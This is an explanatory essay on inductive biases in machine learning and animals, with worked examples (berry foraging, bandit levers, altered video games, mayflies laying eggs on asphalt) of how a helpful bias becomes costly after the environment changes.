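# When inductive biases meet the wrong environment: why fast learners fail after a change

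## What an inductive bias is and when it is in the wrong environment

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some hypotheses or actions over others that fit its data equally well. The term comes from machine learning, but animals and people have inductive biases too. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, and many image-recognition networks are wired to treat a cat in the left corner of a picture like a cat in the right corner. Neither learned this from its own experience. A bias helps when it suits the environment, because the learner then needs very little evidence. If the environment changes but the bias doesn't, the preference that made the learner fast can make it slow, rigid or confidently wrong.

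### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose a forager arrives in a forest where berries are red or green, round or oblong, and smooth or hairy. That gives eight kinds, and the forager has eaten four. Whether smooth or hairy, the red round berries were safe and the green oblong ones made it ill. The rules "red berries are safe" and "round berries are safe" both fit these results, but they give different predictions for a red oblong berry, and nothing the forager has tasted favours one rule over the other.

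If the forager favoured neither rule and went by the evidence alone, it would never know anything about a kind of berry it had not eaten. Four kinds remain untried, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways of sorting them into safe and poisonous, all consistent with the four tastings. Each untried kind is safe in eight of these and poisonous in the other eight. Eating a fifth kind cuts the sixteen to eight, which again split evenly over each kind that is left. If the forager instead considers only rules that mention a single feature, just the red rule and the round rule fit the four tastings. Eating one red oblong berry then decides between them, which settles every other kind as well.

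Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no bias cannot go beyond its examples. The no-free-lunch theorems later made a related, more general point. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples, and *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) still uses that definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) repeats a stricter definition, also Mitchell's, in which the bias is the set of assumptions that must be added to the data for the learner's predictions to follow logically. A program that sees one white swan and predicts that every later swan will be white is in effect assuming that all swans have the same colour, and its predictions will be correct if they do.

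### Hard and soft, built-in and learned

The forager with single-feature rules cannot learn that only berries that are both red and round are safe. A red oblong berry makes it ill, so it settles on roundness. Then a green round berry makes it ill too, and no rule it can form fits what it has eaten. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, described this difficulty in the concept-learning programs of their day. If a program's language for concepts is fixed and unsuitable, the program may be unable to describe a new concept and therefore unable to learn it. Such a bias is a hard constraint that more examples cannot overcome.

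A soft bias is a preference that enough evidence can override. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with curve fitting. Forbidding high powers of x in a polynomial is a hard constraint. A soft bias allows them but adds a penalty such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient on $x^j$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty on a coefficient of $x^{10}$ is 256 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of $x^2$. The fit is therefore a straight line when the data lie on one, and it uses higher powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. A 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, at every data set size and on all three test problems. Wilson also cites work in which networks with a soft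 preference for a symmetry often matched networks with the symmetry built in when the data had it exactly, and did much better when the symmetry was approximate or absent.

Biases differ in origin as well as in strictness. Design or evolution fixes a built-in bias, such as the gosling's instinct or the image network's wiring, before the learner has any experience. A learned bias comes from earlier experience or training and carries over to new tasks. Engineers produce learned biases on purpose through meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns further tasks of the same kind quickly. The boundary between built-in and learned depends on whose experience one counts. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) treats evolution as a very slow learning process, and on that view the gosling's lineage learned the bias that is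 built into the gosling.

A learned bias can also lie partly outside the learner. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks that start from weights found by MAML, a meta-learning method that searches for weights from which a few training steps reach a good solution to a new task. The experiments suggest that part of the bias lies in which solutions are easy to reach from those weights, which depends on the training procedure and the incoming data as well as on the network.

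### Priors, horizons and regret

The standard mathematical form of a bias is a prior, the set of probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees data. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Yudkowsky uses an urn of ten balls to show how much predictions depend on the prior. Someone draws three red balls in a row without putting them back. An observer who knows that the urn started with five red and five white balls now gives the next ball a 2/7 chance of being red, since two of the remaining seven are red. A second observer, who thinks that each ball had the same unknown probability of being red, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, gives it a 4/5 chance. Both would have said 1/2 before the first draw, so the same three balls moved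 their estimates in opposite directions. A third observer, who is sure that each ball had an independent 1/4 chance of being red, says 1/4 whatever the earlier draws were.

A prior that gives a hypothesis zero probability is a hard constraint, because updating multiplies the prior and so can never raise it above zero. Any nonzero prior is a soft constraint, but a very small one can act like a hard one in practice. If the odds against the truth start at a trillion to one and each observation favours the truth by two to one, a learner needs about forty observations to overcome them. A learner that gets only twenty will behave as if its bias were hard. Whether a soft bias acts like a hard one therefore depends on the learner's horizon, or lifetime, which is the number of steps it has to learn and act.

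The linguists Rawski and Heinz question whether the hard/soft distinction makes sense, arguing that every learner works under a hard constraint because the set of hypotheses it can compute is fixed. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that in large neural networks the bias depends less on those outer limits than on the preferences within them. Both claims can be true, and for a learner with a short life, the strength of a preference matters more than whether it is classed as hard or soft.

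Learned priors can also be soft, meaning that enough data can override them. In the experiment in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026), an image classifier's updating method learned how conditions tend to drift by training only on gradual changes in image corruption. The experimenters then switched the corruption abruptly. After 40 updates with 15 labelled images each, or 600 images in total, the error had fallen by about 58 per cent from its level just after the switch.

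A meta-trained system's prior is usually about tasks. A task distribution is the set of tasks a learner may meet and the probability of each, and meta-learning tunes the system to the distribution its trainers used. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) gives a common version of this prior, in which the parameters $\phi_t$ for task $t$ come from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\theta, \sigma^2 I)$ around a shared centre $\theta$. Training on many tasks finds $\theta$. On a new task the learner starts near $\theta$, and the smaller $\sigma$ is, the more data it needs to move away.

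Much of the evidence about learned biases comes from reinforcement learning, in which a learner works out from rewards and punishments, with nobody supplying the right answers, which action to take in which situation. The simplest such task is the two-armed bandit: two levers, or arms, each with its own unknown probability of paying out, and a fixed number of pulls. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, score performance on it by cumulative regret,

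$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the expected payout of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen at pull $t$. An agent that spends 100 pulls on an arm that pays 80 per cent of the time, next to one that pays 90, has a regret of 10. This version compares the agent with a player who knows the better arm from the start. Other comparisons give other numbers, so a regret figure means little until one states the better-informed learner behind it.

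In reinforcement learning, an agent's biases affect what it tries as well as what it concludes. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one of eleven levers always gave a small reward, but the size of that reward revealed which of the other ten gave the large one. The trained agent pulled the informative lever first, giving up 0.85 of expected immediate reward, and then went straight to the lever with the large reward. This habit works well as long as the first lever's reward still shows where the large one is.

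### A benefit with a condition attached

Yudkowsky's essay is an early informal statement of the whole problem. He writes that more inductive bias means faster learning, but only if the bias concentrates probability on sequences of observations that actually occur, and he calls incorrect biases "worse than nothing". Probabilities sum to one, so the more a prior assigns to sequences that never occur, the less it can assign to those that do. The learner then learns more slowly, fails to learn, or moves in the wrong direction.

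Botvinick and colleagues reached the same condition in their review while examining why early deep reinforcement learning needed so much more data than people do. They attributed this to networks changing their weights in small steps and to generic networks having weak inductive biases. A learner that considers a narrow range of hypotheses finds the correct one sooner, provided the range contains it. Botvinick and colleagues say a learner can use past experience to choose its biases, which is reasonable so long as the future resembles the past.

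Formal guarantees for learned biases have the same limit. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved that, under certain restrictions, a set of hypotheses that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment. His theorem gives no cover for tasks from a different one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which concerns networks trained to approximate an ideal Bayesian predictor, contains a more exact condition. Let $w_\nu$ be the probability of environment $\nu$ in training and $w'_\nu$ its probability in use. The guarantee carries over if some constant $C$ satisfies $w'_\nu \le C w_\nu$ for every environment, and it gets weaker as $C$ grows. If the predictor ends up in one single environment that made up a thousandth of training, $C$ is 1,000. If training gave that environment no weight, no finite $C$ exists and the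 guarantee lapses. (The predictor might still do well. It would just be luck, as far as the theorem goes.)

### Three tests

Poor performance after a change has many possible causes, and a bias is only one of them. It makes sense to speak of a wrong-environment failure when three things are true:

1. The bias helped the learner in the original environment, where evolution, design or training formed it.
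2. The learner performs worse in the new environment.
3. A learner without that bias would do better in the new environment.

In the third condition, "without that bias" refers to a learner that has a weaker preference, or one formed elsewhere, but is otherwise the same and gets the same data over the same number of steps. A learner with no bias at all would be the wrong comparison, since the forager with no bias learned nothing about untried berries. The number of steps has to match because a learner with a soft bias may do worse than its rival over twenty steps but equally well over two thousand.

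A forager that guesses at random when it first meets mushrooms does badly out of ignorance. This is not a case of a bias in the wrong environment, because the forager has no misleading preference about mushrooms to remove. Too little data doesn't count either, if the rival learner does just as badly on the same few examples and both improve with more. Nor does a bias that was always bad, such as a taste for poisonous berries in a forest that never had any other kind, because it never helped. A fall in performance proves very little on its own, since the new environment may be harder for every learner.

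Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with the necessary control. They trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each. For some agents the arms were linked, so that the two payout probabilities always added up to one; for others they were independent. The experimenters then froze the weights and tested every agent on every kind of bandit. The agents with linked training all beat the agent trained on independent arms when the arms were linked, but that agent did better when the arms were independent. An agent that relies on the link and finds that the left arm pays 80 per cent of the time has reason to assume that the right arm pays 20 per cent and avoid it, even when it actually pays 90. Because the weights were frozen, the experiment shows how much the bias hurts performance within a single 100-pull episode,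 but not how quickly further training would remove it.

One shift in the same experiment did little harm. Agents trained on linked arms with payouts of 25 and 75 per cent also did well when the payouts changed to 40 and 60 per cent but the link between the arms stayed the same. They did about as well as agents trained on the new payouts.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "negative transfer" when experience from earlier tasks makes a learner perform worse than it would have without that experience. Mäkinen and colleagues give the example of type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which share symptoms even though the body fails to produce insulin in type 1 and fails to respond to it in type 2. A model that has learned from the shared symptoms can start with the wrong assumptions about a patient group with the other mechanism. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals an evolutionary trap.

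### Two things called adaptation

People call a learner adaptive for two different abilities. One is learning quickly on familiar kinds of task, such as finding the better arm of another linked bandit within a few pulls. The other is adjusting when the kind of task changes, such as when the arms stop being linked. A strong bias supplies the first ability and can take away the second, so saying that a system "adapts quickly" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which ability is meant.

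An agent may adapt quickly to a change because its training included changes of that kind. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on bandits whose payouts drifted during play, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The agent learned to update faster in the volatile episodes, and it beat a standard learning rule with the best single fixed learning rate. But its training had included both slow and fast episodes, so we can't tell from this result how it would cope with a kind of change left out of training.

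Roy and colleagues place robots on a spectrum between fast learning and flexibility. When the environment and the task are tightly constrained, as in a factory, a very strong bias lets a robot learn quickly and reliably from little data, but the resulting robot is specialised and generalises poorly. Weaker biases allow more flexibility but require more data. By their standard, a truly autonomous system must keep functioning for so long that "almost every prior assumption is eventually violated".

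## How a strong bias speeds learning, and what it costs when wrong

A strong bias speeds learning in two ways. It leaves fewer hypotheses for the evidence to rule out, and it keeps the learner from reading too much into noise, the chance variation in its data. A wrong bias has the same two effects, but it also leads the learner to discount the true hypothesis.

### Fewer hypotheses to rule out

Botvinick and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one covering food and the other covering an empty well. Harlow used each pair for six rounds, sometimes swapping left and right, then introduced a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one grab to learn which of two new objects covered the food. They had learned that the food stayed with one object regardless of position, so they had only two hypotheses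 to choose between, and one result was enough to do it.

A guarantee from learning theory puts numbers on this kind of saving. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a simple version of it. The learner gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ and then sees $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

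where $\hat R(h)$ is the share of those examples that $h$ gets wrong and $R(h)$ is the share it will get wrong among new examples from the same source.

Suppose a learner wants 95 per cent confidence that its error on new examples is at most 0.1 above its error on the training examples. If it spreads its prior evenly over 16 rules, 289 training examples are enough. If it spreads the prior over a million rules, it needs 841. Each tenfold cut in a rule's prior probability adds about 115 examples, so the learner needs 1,532 if the true rule had a prior probability of one in a trillion. These figures are upper limits, and learners often need far fewer examples, but they illustrate how a bias reduces the data needed to learn the rules it favours and increases the data needed to learn the rest.

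In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney adds that a strong bias reduces computation because the learner has fewer hypotheses to search. Turney also points out that an incorrect bias is better weak than strong.

### Less sensitivity to noise

Take a lever with an unknown pay rate $p$, the probability that a pull pays one unit. Two agents estimate $p$ from different priors. The confident agent has a Beta(18,2) prior, which works as if it had already seen 18 wins and 2 losses. The neutral agent has a Beta(1,1) prior, under which every pay rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a Beta($a,b$) prior, an agent that has seen $w$ wins and $l$ losses estimates the pay rate as

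$$\hat p = \frac{a+w}{a+b+w+l}.$$

Before its first pull, the confident agent's estimate is 0.9 and the neutral agent's is 0.5.

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three terms. If $y$ is the result of the next pull, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat p)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-p\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-\mathbb{E}[\hat p])^2\big] + \sigma^2.$$

The averages are taken over all the data the agent might have received. The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average estimate is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one possible dataset to another. The third, $\sigma^2$, is the noise in the next pull, which no learner can remove. For the lever, this noise equals $p(1-p)$, whichever agent is predicting.

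After ten pulls, the two terms that depend on the agent are as follows.

| True pay rate | Agent | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Confident | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | Neutral | 0.83 | 0.0044 | 0.0063 | 0.0107 |
| 0.2 | Confident | 0.67 | 0.2178 | 0.0018 | 0.2196 |
| 0.2 | Neutral | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0111 | 0.0136 |

The confident agent has the lower variance at both pay rates because the twenty results it started with reduce the weight of the ten new ones. At a true rate of 0.9, its error is about a tenth of the neutral agent's. At 0.2, its error is sixteen times the neutral agent's, and nearly all of it is squared bias. More data shrinks the bias slowly. After 100 pulls at 0.2, the confident agent's average estimate is still about 0.32.

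In an appendix, Turney distinguishes statistical bias, the average error in the first term, from inductive bias. A strong, correct inductive bias can lower both statistical bias and variance, as it does for the confident agent at 0.9. Usually a learner can't rely on having such a bias, and reducing one term increases the other. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat gave this problem its name in neural-network research in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*.

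In Turney's model, a little noise is enough to make a correct instinct more reliable than memorisation. A learner must classify 32 cases, and each label has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, both in training and in the test. A learner that memorises its training labels gets a perfect test score 53 per cent of the time, while one that ignores them and follows a correct instinct does so 72 per cent of the time. But if the instinct is wrong about even one case, the chance of a perfect score falls below 1 per cent, because the test label for that case would also have to be wrong.

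Rules of thumb may help people in the same way. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review cases in which using less information made judgements more accurate. They also treat which environments suit a given rule as a separate research question.

### When to give up on a lever

Estimates matter because agents act on them. Suppose each agent has a life of 100 pulls and a safe alternative that it knows pays at a rate of 0.5. It keeps pulling the lever while its estimate of the lever's rate is at least 0.5. Once it switches to the safe alternative, it can't go back.

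The formula for $\hat p$ implies that an agent stays as long as $a+w \ge b+l$, so the neutral agent leaves as soon as its losses outnumber its wins, while the confident agent leaves only when its losses exceed its wins by 17.

Start with a good lever, one that pays at 0.9. Let $x$ be the chance that losses ever get ahead of wins. The first pull loses with probability 0.1, which puts losses ahead at once. Otherwise wins lead by one, and losses must gain a net one twice over, which has probability $x^2$. So

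$$x = 0.1 + 0.9x^2,$$

and the relevant solution is $x = 1/9$. The neutral agent leaves a good lever for good in about 11 per cent of lives, nearly always because the very first pull lost. In those lives it leaves after 1.25 pulls on average and gives up 0.4 on each of the remaining 98.75, which comes to 39.5. Averaged over all lives, the loss is 4.4. The confident agent leaves with probability $(1/9)^{17}$, so it loses almost nothing.

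Now let the lever pay at only 0.2. Each pull adds an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ to the lead of losses over wins, so the confident agent needs $17/0.6$, or about 28, pulls to leave. Each of those costs it 0.3 compared with the safe alternative, for a total of 8.5. The neutral agent leaves after 1.7 pulls on average and loses 0.5. (All these losses are regret relative to a player who knows the lever's rate from the start.)

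If $q$ is the chance that the lever is bad, the confident prior is better on balance when

$$8.5q < 0.5q + 4.4(1-q),$$

that is, when $q$ is below about 35 per cent. A prior that is badly wrong in a quarter of environments can still be the better one to have, at least against this particular rival.

However, a much milder prior, Beta(3,1), beats both over most of the range. Only the difference between $a$ and $b$ affects when an agent leaves. With Beta(3,1), it leaves when losses lead by three. With a good lever, this happens in one life in 729, and the average loss is about 0.05. With a bad lever, the agent loses 1.5. Each unit of tolerance cuts the chance of leaving a good lever ninefold, so the first few units prevent nearly all the loss from bad luck. Every further unit adds 0.5 to the loss when the lever is bad. The confident prior beats Beta(3,1) only if fewer than about 0.8 per cent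 of levers are bad. Much of its loss on bad levers therefore comes from extra strength that adds little benefit on good ones.

### Longer lives and reversible choices

The 35 per cent threshold depends on how long the agents live and on the rule that an agent can't return to the lever after leaving it. The next table compares the confident and neutral agents again under other conditions. In the last row, an agent that has left can still see the reward the lever would have given, keeps updating its estimate and can switch back without penalty.

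| Life and rule | Neutral agent's loss, good lever | Confident agent's loss, bad lever | Confident prior is better if the chance of a bad lever is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pulls, leaving final | 0.8 | 6.0 | 13% |
| 100 pulls, leaving final | 4.4 | 8.5 | 35% |
| 1,000 pulls, leaving final | 44 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 100 pulls, free return | 0.06 | 8.7 | 0.8% |

When leaving is final, a long life favours the confident agent, even though it also gives the neutral agent more time to gather its own evidence. The neutral agent's mistake reduces its reward on every remaining pull, while the confident agent's mistake wastes about 28 pulls, no matter how many more follow. In a life of only 20 pulls, however, the confident agent hardly ever leaves a bad lever, so it loses nearly all of the 6 units at stake.

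When an agent can freely return to a lever it has abandoned, a strong prior is worth having only if bad levers are very rare. A neutral agent that abandons a good lever after an unlucky first pull soon sees the lever pay out and goes back, so its average loss falls from 4.4 to 0.06. The threshold for how rare bad levers must be is the same over a life of 1,000 pulls. Most of the confident prior's value in the original problem therefore came from preventing a mistake that the agent could not undo.

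While the confident agent is wrong about the lever, it keeps pulling it and so collects evidence against its own view. A strong prior doesn't guarantee this advantage in other problems, and a pessimistic agent that never tried the lever would collect no such evidence. Mixing some broad prior into the strong one would reduce the number of pulls below 28, but the agent would do slightly worse when the lever is good.

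Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a more general limit on the cost of a misspecified prior, one that differs from the true distribution of environments. Their simplest result concerns Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one possible set of payout rates at random from its current beliefs and then pulls the lever that is best in that draw. Let $H$ be the horizon, $B$ the largest possible gap between the average payouts of two levers, and $\epsilon$ the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and the wrong prior give to any event. The wrong prior then costs at most

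$$2H^2\epsilon B.$$

The bound grows with the square of the horizon $H$ because the wrong prior can change the agent's choice at any of the $H$ steps, and each changed choice can affect the reward at every later step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the loss over 10 pulls is at most 2 units. Over 100 pulls the formula gives 200, which is more than the agent could earn in total, so the bound is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case this bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

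In the long run, a Bayesian learner's prior is good enough if it has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the real environment some probability, however small. But as Simchowitz and colleagues point out, that is little help to a news site that may get only a few attempts to recommend articles before a new visitor leaves.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Whether the confident prior helps on balance depends on how common bad levers are, and the agent can't work that out from its own design. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) makes the point more general with a no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error on as many problems as the other. The theorem counts only errors on cases outside the training data, and it holds for measures such as the number of wrong answers.

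There are 16 possible cases for the forager's four untried kinds of berry. Any prediction about one kind is right in half of the cases, so every learner gets an average of two kinds out of four right, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the simplest rule suggests.

In Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, the central formula concerns search, the task of finding good values of an unknown function, and a similar one covers learning. The probability that algorithm $A$ reaches performance level $\phi$ is

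$$P(\phi \mid A) = \sum_f P(\phi \mid f, A)\,P(f),$$

where $f$ ranges over all possible problems. The factor $P(\phi \mid f, A)$ describes the algorithm, and $P(f)$ describes the world. An algorithm does well to the extent that the two line up. If all problems are equally likely, every algorithm comes out the same.

Cross-validation, which seems beyond dispute, tests several candidate algorithms on held-out data and picks the one that did best. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that did worst, yet over all possible problems it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Hardly anyone would use anti-cross-validation, which suggests that scientists share an assumption about $P(f)$, the probability of each possible problem, that nobody has managed to write down.

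Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems don't resemble a uniform draw. They measure the structure in data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so a uniform draw almost always gives data with no pattern to learn. Real data sets and their labels compress far too well to have plausibly come from a uniform draw.

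Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns of the same kind. GPT-2 language models with random, untrained weights generated simple sequences of ten symbols far more often than complex ones. In another experiment, they turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column and gave these to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, even though their bias towards local visual patterns was of no use there. They conclude that a single flexible learner with a soft preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems, and that the theorems should play no part in debates about which biases to build in.

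Wolpert had already answered part of this. He uses the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for comparing algorithms, and never claimed that real problems follow it. He also points out that showing $P(f)$ to be non-uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because a non-uniform world might favour the other one. Goldblum and colleagues fill that gap with evidence about which kinds of problem are more common in practice, and evidence that networks favour the same kinds. Their case is strong as an empirical claim about the data sets people have collected, but it doesn't guarantee that the next data set will be similar.

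A general preference for simplicity is only of limited help to a learner whose environment changes. "Red berries are safe" and "round berries are safe" are equally simple rules, and a lever with a reward rate of 0.2 is no more complicated than one with a rate of 0.9. A forager's bias can therefore become wrong when it moves from one simple environment to another. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems that no-free-lunch theorems describe from a trained model's failures on data unlike its training data.

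### People playing altered video games

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's expectations speed them up and what happens when those expectations are wrong. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that changed how things looked, or in one case how the ladders worked, but kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to finish quickly but didn't tell them the goal.

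| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
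| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the version with misleading appearances, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and the door looked like dangers. Comparing this version with the plain-block version separates the effect of a wrong expectation from the effect of a missing one. Compared with players who saw plain blocks, players were 2.5 minutes faster when familiar appearances were accurate and 1.8 minutes slower when they were misleading. The plain-block players are close to the right control group for a wrong-environment failure, because they were ordinary people who could not apply this one bias. The evidence for the slowdown (p < 0.05) is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the speedup (p < 0.01).

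The largest effects came from very general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave similarly. The 20-minute average for the hardest version is probably too low, because many players gave up before finishing and the time limit was 30 minutes.

Altering a game can also make it harder simply by adding clutter. To check for this, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learner with an added drive to explore on altered versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. The learner took about as long as on the unaltered game when they hid the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the clues to where one can walk and climb. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to the learner's image-processing network, which has a built-in bias towards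 treating similar patterns alike.

In an earlier comparison on the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the learner needed about 4 million with either. Even with the unfamiliar graphics, which removed many of their clues, people were about 600 times more efficient than the learner, presumably because they still had many other useful expectations.

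A last, very simple game contained a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The thirty people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Random movement would work terribly in the larger game, but here it took the agent through the empty space, where the players saw no reason to look.

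## Which changes in an environment make a bias inaccurate

A change in the environment makes a bias inaccurate only if it affects something the bias predicts or a choice the bias determines. For example, a wet year may bring more berries, new birds and muddier paths, but a forager who expects red berries to be safe can ignore all of this as long as red berries stay safe.

### Measuring the cost of a wrong expectation

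Suppose that red berries have been safe 99 per cent of the time. A confident forager gives the next one a 99 per cent chance of being safe, while a cautious forager gives it 90 per cent. Information theory scores a forecast by how surprising the outcome is, which is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits if the forecaster gave that outcome probability $q$. The result of a fair coin toss therefore has a surprise of one bit. A safe red berry has a surprise of 0.01 bits for the confident forager and 0.15 bits for the cautious one. A poisonous red berry has a surprise of 6.6 bits for the confident forager and 3.3 bits for the cautious one.

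Some of this surprise is unavoidable, because even a forager who knows the true rate can't tell which berry will be the bad one. The extra cost of expecting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $x$ ranges over the possible outcomes, here "safe" and "poisonous". It is zero when the expectation is exactly right.

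| Red berries that are actually safe | Extra bits per berry, expecting 99% | Extra bits per berry, expecting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 96% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 5.51 | 2.54 |

Before any change, the confident forager's average loss is 0.10 bits per berry lower than the cautious one's. Once red berries are safe only half the time, its loss is about 1.6 bits higher. The two losses are equal when about 96 per cent of red berries are safe, so a fall from 99 to 95 per cent is enough to make the stronger expectation the worse one. A forager that assigned zero probability to poisonous red berries would have an infinite loss on the first one it met, because its expectation would be a hard constraint.

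The divergence also quantifies the training guarantee for approximate Bayesian predictors. If no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the divergence between the mixtures of environments in use and in training is at most $\log_2 C$ bits, or about 10 bits when $C$ is 1,000.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $x$ be what the learner observes, such as a berry's colour, and $y$ what it wants to know, such as whether the berry is safe. The divergence for the two together splits into two parts:

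$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big) + \sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x)\big).$$

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ doesn't. For example, red berries might become more common but stay as safe as before. A forager's expectations about how often it will see each colour become less accurate, but its predictions of safety don't, as long as they were right for every colour. Real learners tend to be accurate only where they had plenty of data, so covariate shift can still make their predictions worse by giving them more of the cases they seldom saw.

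Concept shift changes $p(y\mid x)$, for example when half of the red berries become poisonous. The second part then grows, and the old expectation is wrong even for the most familiar berries.

Label shift changes how common each value of $y$ is, but poisonous and safe berries each look and smell the same as before. Suppose 90% of poisonous berries smell bitter and 10% of safe ones do. If half of all berries are poisonous, a bitter one is poisonous with probability 0.9. If only one berry in a hundred is poisonous, that probability falls to 1/12. A poisonous berry is still nine times as likely to smell bitter as a safe one, but a forager that keeps rejecting every bitter berry now throws away eleven safe ones for each poisonous one.

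These three terms apply to prediction. A learner that also acts can do worse when payoffs change, when its actions have different results than before, when it meets something unlike anything it has met before, or when another agent learns to exploit its habits.

### Mayflies on a dry road

The best-documented failures of this kind in nature involve a cue that no longer indicates what it used to. Mayflies lay their eggs on water, which they recognise by the light it reflects. Smooth water reflects mainly horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate horizontally, and mayflies can detect this polarisation. For most of their history, a large surface that reflected such light was nearly always water.

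*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports that six species of mayfly swarmed and mated above a dry asphalt road a few metres from a mountain creek near Budapest, and laid their eggs on the road. Each female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none survive on asphalt.

To find out why, the researchers laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and changed their positions at random. They counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. The table combines their counts for one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, over three evenings. Each figure in the last column is relative to the shiny black plastic on the same evenings.

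| Surface | Polarisation of reflected light | Landings per 100 on the black plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 100 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 18 |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 4 |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 2 |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | 1 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | under 1 |

The comparisons rule out most other explanations. The white plastic was the same material as the black, so it presumably smelled the same. The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, and the foil was among the brightest surfaces. The sheets did not differ in temperature. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers carried it flat. When they held it upright, the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarised, and the mayflies stopped swarming over it.

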